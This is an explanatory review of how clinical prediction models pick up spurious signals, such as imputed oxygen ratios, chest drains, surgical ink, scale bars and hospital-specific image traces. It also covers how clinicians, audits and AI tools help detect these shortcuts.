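But the ratings could reveal the false friend only where lung health and intubation led to different predictions. For a patient with a high ratio, healthy lungs suggest a low risk and a breathing tube suggests a higher one, so the clinicians and the data disagreed. For a patient with a ratio of 100, poor lungs and a probable breathing tube both suggest a high risk. Clinicians would approve of a rule about such patients, and the gap in rank would be small even if much of the rule's weight came from intubation.

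### Were the clinicians wrong about age?

Two of the disputed rules described patients with a median age of about 81 and fairly good coma scores. The clinicians ranked these groups 48 and 44 places higher in risk than a ranking by recorded deaths did. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that the clinicians overestimated the danger of old age, and that being over 80 does not automatically raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's condition is otherwise good. They suggest that clinicians may need further training on this.

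The median oxygen ratio reported for both groups was 332.6, exactly the filled-in value, so many of these patients had probably never had the test. Staff tend to skip it when a patient seems to be breathing well, so the low mortality may partly reflect staff's earlier judgement at the bedside. The raters had no way of knowing this. More than half of all patients had the filled-in value, so it was also the median for the whole sample, and the screen would have shown the same typical ratio for the elderly group as for everyone else.

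The same value was the median in three other groups that the clinicians rated as too dangerous. The patients in these groups had low heart rates and reduced consciousness. So the missing ratios might have contributed to five of the six disagreements in this direction. Doctors may also admit only the fitter 80-year-olds to intensive care, which would make old age look less harmful than it is.

The evidence that the clinicians were wrong is stronger for urea and for bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails. They underestimated the risk in four groups with high levels of one or both, though earlier studies had linked both substances to death in seriously ill patients. Patients in at least two of these groups had fairly good coma scores, which may have reassured the clinicians.

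A gap in rank therefore does not show whether the clinicians or the data are at fault. In each case, the team looked for an explanation in the database and blamed the clinicians if they found none. This favours the data, because it treats any data fault the team could not trace as a clinician error.

### How missing values become features

A gap in a medical record often reflects a decision not to measure something. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, studied MIMIC-II with the kind of additive model that Caruana's team had used for pneumonia. In their version of the data, 60% of patients had no oxygen ratio, and the mean ratio was about 323. The risk curve fell as the ratio improved, as it should, but also had a deep notch at 323. They explain that clinicians can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch how quickly the colour returns. If it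 returns quickly, they assume the blood oxygen is good and do not measure the ratio.

Imputation can harm patients whose measured ratio is close to the imputed value, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have no measurement, and 30 of them (5%) die. Another 20 patients have a measured ratio of about 323, and three of them (15%) die. After imputation, all 620 patients have the same value in the data, with 33 deaths among them, so the model predicts a risk of about 5%. The next patient with a measured ratio of 323 gets that prediction instead of 15%. The model's overall accuracy hardly suffers, because the prediction is right for the 600 patients with no measurement.

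Doctors can't fix this by editing the curve, because patients with a missing ratio and patients with a real ratio of 323 are at the same point on it. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate code, such as −1, so that the model can estimate the two risks separately. This protects the patients with a real ratio of 323. But the model would still use the absence of a test as a predictor, and so would rely indirectly on the judgement of whoever decided not to order it. Its predictions would be reliable only in hospitals where staff skip the test for the same reasons.

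Statisticians distinguish three ways values go missing. A value is missing completely at random if every patient is equally likely to lack it, as when a laboratory drops a few samples. It is missing at random if the chance depends only on other recorded variables, such as age. It is missing not at random if the chance also depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. The oxygen ratio seems to be missing not at random, since staff skip the test when they expect a good result.

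Chen and colleagues propose a simple check for whether values are missing completely at random, which is the harmless case. If they are, patients without them should have the same average risk as everyone else, so the model should give the code for "missing" a score of about zero. Bilirubin in MIMIC-II failed this check. The researchers also trained models to predict which values would be missing. The AUROC was above 0.84 for seven of nine variables, and about 0.98 or higher for sodium and urea. Some of the patterns had mundane causes. For example, the laboratory panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium too. Others probably reflected a doctor's judgement. Urea, for instance, was missing more often in patients with a normal temperature.

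More advanced imputation can make the problem worse. These methods estimate a missing value from patients who are similar in other respects, but they can learn only from patients who had the test, who tend to be sicker. When Chen and colleagues tried two popular methods on the oxygen ratio, both filled in lower values than the untested patients probably had. This mixed healthy people in with patients who had poor lungs, and so lowered the predicted risk for anyone with a ratio up to about 800. It also removed the notch that might have alerted someone to the problem.

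Filling in values that a hospital used to leave blank can also distort a model's predictions. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 usually meant a normal pulse that nobody had recorded. The additive model subtracted 0.04 points for a 0 and added 0.22 points for rates between 38 and 125, although the data included no patients in that range. If a hospital entered real heart rates, the model's estimated odds of death would therefore be about 30% higher for a patient with a normal pulse than for the same patient with a 0.

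Chen and colleagues wrote a program that can find some of these faults without a clinician. It looks for sudden spikes in a curve at the variable's mean, and it flagged four of the 13 continuous variables in MIMIC-II. Someone with clinical experience still has to explain a spike, because the database contains no mention of the fingertip test.

The San Francisco raters might have objected if they had known that 332.6 had been filled in for a missing value. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed French trauma clinicians about a patient who might be in shock from blood loss and whose haemoglobin value was missing. When the survey supplied the average haemoglobin of other patients, almost all of the 23 who answered said that it did not help them decide. When values were missing from the risk scores they already use, clinicians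 mostly relied on the patient's history and other findings, and some assumed the worst. The survey was small, with 20 complete responses from 214 clinicians contacted, but it suggests that filled-in values should be marked as such before experts are asked to judge a model.

### What happened when the team removed the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues next tested whether the clinicians' ratings could improve the model. They sorted the rules into five bins by the size of the gap in rank, then removed the bins one at a time, beginning with the most disputed rules. They tested each version on three sets of patients:

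- held-back patients from MIMIC-II, with the same coding as the training data
- the MIMIC-II patients as they appear in MIMIC-III, after the maintainers had regenerated many of the variables from the raw records
- new patients treated at the same hospital between 2008 and 2012, after it had changed its record software

Removing rules made predictions worse on the held-back MIMIC-II patients. This was expected because the lasso had kept those rules for how well they predicted in such data. On the recoded and the later patients, removing the most disputed rules improved predictions. But performance fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained, probably because too few rules were left to describe the patients.

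The ratings also reduced the amount of data needed to train the model. When the model used only the two bins of rules with the most agreement, its performance on the recoded data levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. This advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested the models on MIMIC-III, so the ratings helped only when the data had changed between training and use.

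A gentler version of the method keeps all the rules but shrinks the weights of the disputed ones. In its simplest form, it adds this penalty to the prediction error:

λ × sum over all rules of (gap in rank ÷ spread of the clinicians' ratings) × size of the rule's weight

A rule loses the most weight when the gap is large and the clinicians agreed with one another. Disagreement among them increases the spread and reduces the penalty. The number λ sets how much the clinicians' judgments affect the model. At zero they have no effect, and at very high values the model keeps only the rules on which the clinicians agree with the data.

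Developers normally choose a number like λ by testing several values on data from held-back patients. That fails here because those data contain the same spurious associations as the training data. With enough held-back patients, the procedure would set λ to zero and discard the clinicians' ratings. Gennatas and colleagues therefore say that developers need a separate set of patients, ideally from another institution, to decide how much weight to give the ratings. A team with such patients could also find some of the faults by ordinary external validation, although the ratings would help it see which rules had failed and why.

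The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. All the patients came from one hospital, and one of the tests measured how well the model performed after the database's maintainers recoded the data. The improvement with fewer rules was statistically significant, but the significance test compared models trained on ten random subsamples of the same patients, so it is weak evidence about other hospitals. The raters all worked at one university and may have shared habits and blind spots. They also saw only the 126 rules that the lasso had kept, so they could not object to a fault in the outcome or to one spread thinly over many rules.

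### Later models that include expert knowledge

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care*, repeated the method with children on ventilators. Their model predicted whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The data covered 1,436 intubations in two intensive-care units at the same academic medical centre. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules, which took about 20 minutes.

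The ratings agreed well with the data, and the researchers found no major fault. The version without the three most disputed rules did best. Compared with the original model, its AUROC was slightly lower in the unit that supplied the training data (0.814 against 0.817) and higher in the other unit (0.799 against 0.791). The pattern matches the Boston results, but Digitale and colleagues consider the gain too small to matter to patients. They also had no third set of patients on which to choose the best version, so they could only report results for several.

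The most disputed rule described children about 12 hours after intubation who were slightly less sedated than average. The experts gave these children a good chance of coming off the ventilator successfully. None did in the training data, but 20% and 40% did in the two test sets, so the experts were closer to the truth than the training data suggested. But Digitale and colleagues think the short time since intubation may also have misled the experts, who may have pictured a child whom doctors had already judged ready, when the rule covered every child who had reached that point.

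The paper describes a larger problem that clinicians could not have found by rating the rules. The model counted a child as a failure if nobody had tried to remove the tube, so it mainly predicted when clinicians would choose to remove it, not whether the child could have managed without it. Every rule could look sensible to an intensive-care doctor because the rules described the doctors' own decisions.

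Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave experts a more active role in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They built an alarm that warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours, and trained it on second-by-second recordings from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou. They used a random forest to generate 3,198 rules and the lasso to cut these to 389. Three experts then scored how plausible each rule was, and the team reduced the set to 180. A panel of 15 experts looked at the cases in which each rule had raised an alarm, then revised the rules' conditions.

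On patients from MIMIC-III, the revised system had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original random forest with its threshold tuned for this measure. An F1 score is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. The revised system gave fewer false alarms, but it detected slightly fewer of the 2,529 events (1,045 against 1,109), and its median warning came 20 minutes ahead instead of 40. The team also re-tuned the thresholds after the experts' changes, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from medical knowledge.

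The experts' scores also offered little protection against spurious features. Wang and colleagues describe dropping rules that the experts found implausible and that were also among the least accurate third. A spurious rule that predicted well in the training data would therefore have stayed in the model, however implausible it looked.

Experts can also intervene before training. Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020), in *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, predicted deaths among patients with severe asthma in MIMIC-III and wanted their models to avoid spurious correlations. They looked at how laboratory results changed around each drug or procedure, and clinicians picked out the combinations that were relevant to asthma. Models restricted to the corresponding laboratory tests were simpler and performed about as well as before. Scoring the combinations by their statistical association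 with death could not replace the clinicians, because many of the top-scoring combinations made no clinical sense. However, this filter tests only for medical relevance, so the oxygen ratio would have passed it easily.

*Machine learning models' assessment* describes a model that predicts death from heart disease, starting with rules a clinician has approved. The algorithm then chooses which to apply to each patient. This keeps odd rules out, but a rule whose meaning differs between the textbook and the database could still get in.

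In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), the expert writes the features in plain language. A radiologist wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether the outline of the heart is normal, and a language model answered 105 of them from the text of each chest X-ray report. A simple linear model then used the answers to predict 12 labels, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The radiologist had noted beforehand which questions should matter for each label, so the researchers could compare these expectations with the linear model's learned weights.

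For five of the 12 labels, the radiologist considered the question with the largest weight relevant. On average, a relevant question outranked an irrelevant one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. McInerney and colleagues regard this as good agreement, but the radiologist would not have predicted many of the weights, and the comparison does not show which of those are faults. The language model can also introduce artefacts. In a separate test of predicting hospital readmission, narrowed heart arteries were among the strongest predictors when the language model extracted diagnoses from the notes, but not when the researchers used the hospital's diagnosis codes. The researchers therefore suspect that the language model extracted this diagnosis incorrectly.

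## Chest drains, rulers and ink marks in diagnostic images

The San Francisco clinicians missed the filled-in oxygen ratio because it looked like any other number on the screen. Many artefacts in medical images, by contrast, are easy to see. A radiologist recognises a drain on a chest X-ray at once, and a dermatologist would not mistake a ruler or a line of ink for part of a mole. Some image classifiers nevertheless respond to such objects, including one that had approval as a medical device in Europe. A specialist cannot tell from the image whether a classifier is using these objects.

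### A drain in place of a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, a small pneumothorax may appear only as a thin dark rim beside the faint edge of the lung, while the drain appears as a bright line.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained to detect pneumothorax and other conditions. The network was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for the well-known model it copied.

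A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images, and the team scored the network separately on patients with and without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, and the positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

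A doctor inserts a drain after finding the pneumothorax, so a drain in the image means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Such patients may also have several follow-up X-rays, which would help explain why they make up so much of the data. During training, the network could reduce its error on most of the positive images by detecting the drain, without learning to recognise the pneumothorax itself. A patient who has just arrived in an emergency department with chest pain has no drain. The network must rely on whatever it has learned about the pneumothorax, and the absence of a drain lowers the score. Detection matters most for this patient because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

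The asthma rule in the pneumonia model also came from treatment, because treatment had changed which patients died. With chest drains, the diagnosis in the records is correct, but treatment has added an object to the image.

### How a good average hides the untreated patients

Take a test set of 250 patients with pneumothorax, 200 of whom have a drain, and two invented models:

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
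|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumothorax | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Detected by model 1 | 190 (95%) | 30 (60%) | 220 (88%) |
| Detected by model 2 | 170 (85%) | 45 (90%) | 215 (86%) |

Model 1 detects 88% of all patients but only 60% of untreated patients, so its detection rate would fall to 60% in an emergency department where no patient has a drain. Model 2 misses five untreated patients, while model 1 misses 20. A developer who compared only the overall rates would still choose model 1, because model 2 detects 86% of all patients.

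Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers groups of patients who differ in ways that nobody has recorded, and the score mostly reflects the largest group. Specialists can uncover the problem by listing the important subgroups in advance and labelling them in the test data. The team did this for a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 and found that it detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, where a doctor would probably most want help. This method misses any subgroup that the specialists do not think of.

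The radiologist found the drain problem by reviewing errors, which requires no list. In the invented example, model 1 misses 30 patients, and 20 of them have no drain, although only a fifth of all the patients lack one. Someone reviewing those 30 images would have a fair chance of noticing. Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya (2020), in *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, recommend that a radiologist and a machine-learning engineer review a model's failures together, though they admit this is difficult and expensive. Error review also depends on somebody spotting the pattern, and a rare subgroup may have too few errors for a pattern to appear.

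Software can do some of the work of finding spurious features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering method to group pneumothorax images by the network's internal representations, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. Somebody would still have to look at the images to see that drains were the difference. The same method did not separate the known subgroups well in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

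Cancer pathology has the same problem. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in that field, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup as well as an overall AUROC. Its subgroups include previously treated patients and slides from different scanners.

### The same gap in a second collection

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a new model and a different collection, CheXpert, which has 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned from published guides what drains look like. They then labelled the drains separately and discarded any image on which they could not agree. Recognising a drain evidently takes little training once someone knows to look for it.

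The researchers trained the model on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax. They tested it on other CheXpert images and on ChestX-ray14 images.

| AUROC for pneumothorax | All | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

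More training data improved the scores but narrowed the gap between patients with and without chest drains only slightly. With 4,000 training images, the model scored 0.80 on CheXpert patients with drains and 0.70 on those without. With six times as many images, the difference was still 0.08.

The overall score of 0.81 is midway between 0.85 and 0.77 because this test had equal numbers of pneumothorax images with and without drains. If 80% had shown a drain, as in the ChestX-ray14 test set, the same model would have scored 0.83. A developer could therefore raise the AUROC without changing the model, by testing it on a larger share of patients who had already been treated.

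External validation would have given developers only a partial warning. The overall AUROC fell to 0.74 on the other institution's images, but they might have blamed the drop on different equipment or labelling. The gap between patients with and without drains doubled to 0.16, which they could not have seen without labelling the drains. Doctors at both institutions treat pneumothorax with drains, so the spurious feature still predicted the diagnosis.

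At least one model seems to have avoided the problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial product, Annalise CXR, on 2,557 X-ray studies labelled by three chest radiologists. Its AUROC for simple pneumothorax, the less dangerous form, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. Its developers had trained it to recognise 124 findings, including drains, and Seah and colleagues think this helped. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright during the X-ray, the only subgroup without its own label in training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

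The study did not test a version of the model trained without the extra labels, so it cannot show that the labels were responsible for the result. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, although one co-author, Oakden-Rayner, had no stake in the company.

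### Rulers and surgical ink

Many skin-cancer classifiers are trained on photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light. Kelly and colleagues mention a classifier that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in pictures of cancers. Doctors probably measure the lesions that worry them. Ink marks appear for a similar reason, since surgeons mark the lesions they intend to cut out.

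*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the European-approved classifier on lesions with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. According to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. At those rates, the classifier would wrongly flag about 16 of every 100 harmless lesions without ink and about 54 with it.

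*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, by an overlapping team (Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues), reports a test of a market-approved classifier on 130 lesions, with and without scale bars superimposed on the images. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Physician's Weekly, the bars did not significantly change sensitivity, but four of them reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the classifier flagged every harmless lesion.

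Only two of the scale bars significantly reduced the AUROC, to as low as 0.52. The others that lowered specificity seem to have raised the scores of both harmless and malignant lesions. The classifier could still rank the lesions fairly well, but many more of the harmless ones crossed its fixed threshold. A clinic that put the same scale bar on every picture could therefore get many false alarms even if the classifier's AUROC was fairly good.

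Ink marks can also mislead the doctor who drew them. Suppose a dermatologist marks a suspicious mole, photographs it, and runs the photo through a classifier for a second opinion. The classifier gives a high score partly because of the ink. The dermatologist takes the score as independent support for their suspicion, although it partly reflects that suspicion.

Once a clinic knows about the fault, it can photograph lesions before anyone marks them. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of pictures meant for a classifier, unless its developers have taken steps to counteract their effect. Clinics cannot remove a chest drain for the image, because the patient needs it. Correcting the classifier is harder than changing how the photograph is taken. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of seven visual artefacts in skin images, which concluded that current methods do not remove this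 kind of bias.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

The ink and ruler studies tested objects that researchers already suspected. DeGrave and colleagues looked for features without deciding in advance what they might be. They used an image generator to make pairs of skin pictures that differed only in ways that moved a classifier's output towards or away from cancer. Dermatologists compared each pair and named the differences. They could use the same terms they use for patients, and did not have to guess how the classifier worked.

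Rahman and colleagues summarise the results for five classifiers, which used the pattern of pigment within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Colour balance depends on the camera and the light, so a classifier that relies on it could change its answer when a clinic buys a new camera. A heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced a prediction, might have highlighted the lesion without showing whether the pigment or the colour balance mattered. A later experiment tested whether such maps help clinicians at all.

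The method has two weaknesses. Dermatologists can name only the changes they can see, and a generator may change several things at once. If the pigment darkens and the whole picture turns bluer, the dermatologists can report both changes but cannot tell which one affected the output.

### Adding one disease to a real X-ray

A more controlled test changes only one thing in the image. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a program that adds a finding described in a short text, such as "right upper lobe mass", to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. If a diagnostic model raises its score for a hernia after the program has added only fluid in the lungs, the model is probably using one disease as a proxy for another.

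Such a test works only if the edited images are realistic and show the requested finding. A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images without knowing what the program had been told to add. They found 745 of the 800 images realistic (93%). For six conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested finding. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two conditions. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

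The program also added findings nobody had asked for. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically reasonable because a failing heart often causes the fluid. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions.

The team tested four existing diagnostic models on normal X-rays and their edited versions. All four models' scores changed for conditions the team had not asked the program to add. One model's predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points after unrelated edits. Some of the increases may have been correct, because the program sometimes added fluid or enlarged the heart without being told to.

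Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on a mixture of real and edited images. In external tests, its AUROC improved by 1% to 11% for five of the six conditions. But the model tended to underrate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited training image was meant to show only one. Training on the edited images had therefore introduced a new spurious feature, with the model using the presence of one disease as evidence against the others.

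*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that when a generated edit changes a classifier's answer, the cause may be the classifier's decision rule, the generator's biases, or flaws in the editing procedure. The paper therefore proposes an editing method that uses no generator.

Rahman and colleagues measured this difficulty for skin images. They built an image generator with seven controls, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist for suspicious lesions. Other programs, rather than dermatologists, scored the images. Turning up the pigmentation control raised one program's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the score for blue-whitish veil, another feature on the checklist, by 7.2. A classifier whose output changes with this control may therefore be responding to the veil.

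They also trained classifiers to detect a single checklist feature each, and expected the audit to identify that feature. It failed to identify the veil. The training images with the most and the least veil differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned to detect the vessels instead, which would make the expected answer wrong.

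The team then matched the training images so that they differed mainly in one feature. With this change, the audit found the right feature in all 16 classifiers, which covered four of the seven features. But it also found statistically significant effects in classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn. Effect size, relative to the normal spread of a classifier's scores, distinguished the two groups better than significance did. An expert who sees the output change after an edit therefore also needs to know how much it changes in a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

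### Grouping what a model has learned

In 2023, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues introduced *Reveal to Revise*, or Reveal2Revise, which starts from the model's internal workings instead of from edited images. It looks for unusual patterns in what drives a model's predictions, or for features the model has learned internally, and groups similar ones. A person looks at examples from a group and decides whether they show a sign of disease or an artefact such as a ruler. Developers locate the artefact in the images, retrain or adjust the model so that it relies on the artefact less, and test it again. They can repeat the cycle for the next artefact.

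This saves the expert from looking through thousands of pictures. The researchers tried it on skin-cancer images and on X-rays used to estimate bone age. The expert's decision still depends on whether the examples look suspicious. The expert could easily label a group of pictures with rulers, but would probably accept a group that seemed to show ordinary pigment, even if those pictures also shared one clinic's lighting.

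### A clinician gives instructions to a coding agent

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let clinicians describe the model they wanted in ordinary language. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs), Claude Opus 4.6, then built it. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax model that depended less on chest drains.

The training images came from ChestX-ray14, which has no drain labels. The agent proposed first training a drain detector on a small set of labelled images, and the clinician agreed. On held-back images, the detector found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time. The agent used the detector's labels to balance the training images across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It also trained the network to discard information that would reveal whether a drain was present.

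| Measure | Without the clinician's request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between predictions and drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms that were on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| AUROC without drains, SIIM-ACR images | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUROC without drains, VinDr-CXR images | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUROC without drains, images from Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had played no role, about 16% of the false alarms would have been on images with a drain, so 19% is close to ideal. The AUROC for patients without drains, on whom the earlier models had performed poorly, rose in all five test collections, including four from outside the training data. The main weakness of the evidence is that the same detector supplied the drain labels for training and testing, and nobody checked them by hand.

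At its default threshold, the finished model still detected only 68% of pneumothoraces without a drain and 55% of those with one. In its user guide, the agent wrote that the threshold favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that would be a reason to favour sensitivity. A clinician could catch this mistake without knowing anything about the network.

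Six clinicians tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All six agreed that the agent understood their clinical goals, and three wrote that the models would need extensive external testing. The questionnaire covered their experience of the system and did not test whether they could find spurious features. The experiment shows that an agent can act on a clinician's warning, but it doesn't show that clinicians will identify new faults, because researchers had already known about the drain problem for seven years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced clinicians can find such patterns hard to detect.

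### AI agents that judge learned features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also had an AI system look for the spurious features. They built an extreme case from CheXpert, with 576 images that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 that showed neither. The drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so a model could not learn from the training labels to detect the pneumothorax rather than the drain.

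The team passed the images through an existing image network and then through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person could name. The team kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of images and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe what each feature highlighted and to score it from 0 to 10.

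They did this with two sets of instructions. Under the first, features were scored on whether they marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 scored at least 8. Under the second, which did not single out drains, features were scored on whether they were a spurious cue instead of evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 scored at least 8. These included drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, and the image's border. The team used the high-scoring features to identify what the classifier should ignore, and penalised it during training for relying on them.

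They sorted the test patients into four groups, by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain, and reported the accuracy in the worst group. With this measure, high accuracy in a large group cannot hide low accuracy in a small one. Ordinary training scored 33.3%, and training on balanced data scored 56.0%, which is still poor for a yes-or-no question. Several versions that used the AI's choices matched or exceeded the score from balanced data. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

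Fel and colleagues checked the AI's choices against drain labels from another drain detector. The choices scored about 0.98 under both sets of instructions, on a scale where 1 would mean that the chosen features fully captured the difference between images with and without drains. The main results include no comparison with radiologists' scores for the same 120 features, so they do not show how often a radiologist would have disagreed with the AI, or which would have been right.

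The AI judged each feature by what it highlighted, much as a radiologist would. This made it easy to reject a feature that highlighted a heart-monitor lead. But a feature that highlighted the edge of the lung would look like real evidence and receive a low spuriousness score, even if it predicted pneumothorax only because one hospital's machine produced sharper edges and that hospital treated more pneumothorax patients.

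## Hospital and scanner signals that no clinician can see

A radiologist who suspects that a model relies on chest drains can check which images contain one. But hospitals and machines also leave traces that nobody would think to look for, or that nobody can see. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much such traces can inflate a model's score, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

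A neural network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The combined figure was misleading even for the training hospitals, because the network's AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

The pooled score was higher than either separate score because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In almost three quarters of the pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it, the one with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ignoring the images and assigning each patient their hospital's pneumonia rate, which scored 0.861.

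With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonias, the network's specificity was 71% on the pooled X-rays and 23% on those from Indiana. In Indiana, it would wrongly flag 77 of every 100 people without pneumonia.

The team then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that the network may have used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

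A network also identified which Mount Sinai department had taken a portable X-ray, and was correct for all 6,254 test images. Among patients who had portable X-rays, pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours and distinctive text. These differences were easy to see, but the researchers noticed them only when they inspected the images by hand. Staff who worked with the machines could probably have told them beforehand. Zech and colleagues also suggest that a pneumonia model could use the portable machine as a shortcut, as in the invented example of hospital A, but they did not test this.

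### Changing only where the pneumonia cases came from

The drop in Indiana is not conclusive on its own. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the true AUROC there could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885. The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. And networks trained on X-rays from only one of the two hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

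Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
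| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on patients from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five networks by their scores on held-back patients from the training hospitals would have picked the one that performed worst in Indiana.

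### COVID-19 classifiers

Several groups reported in 2020 that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noted that these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

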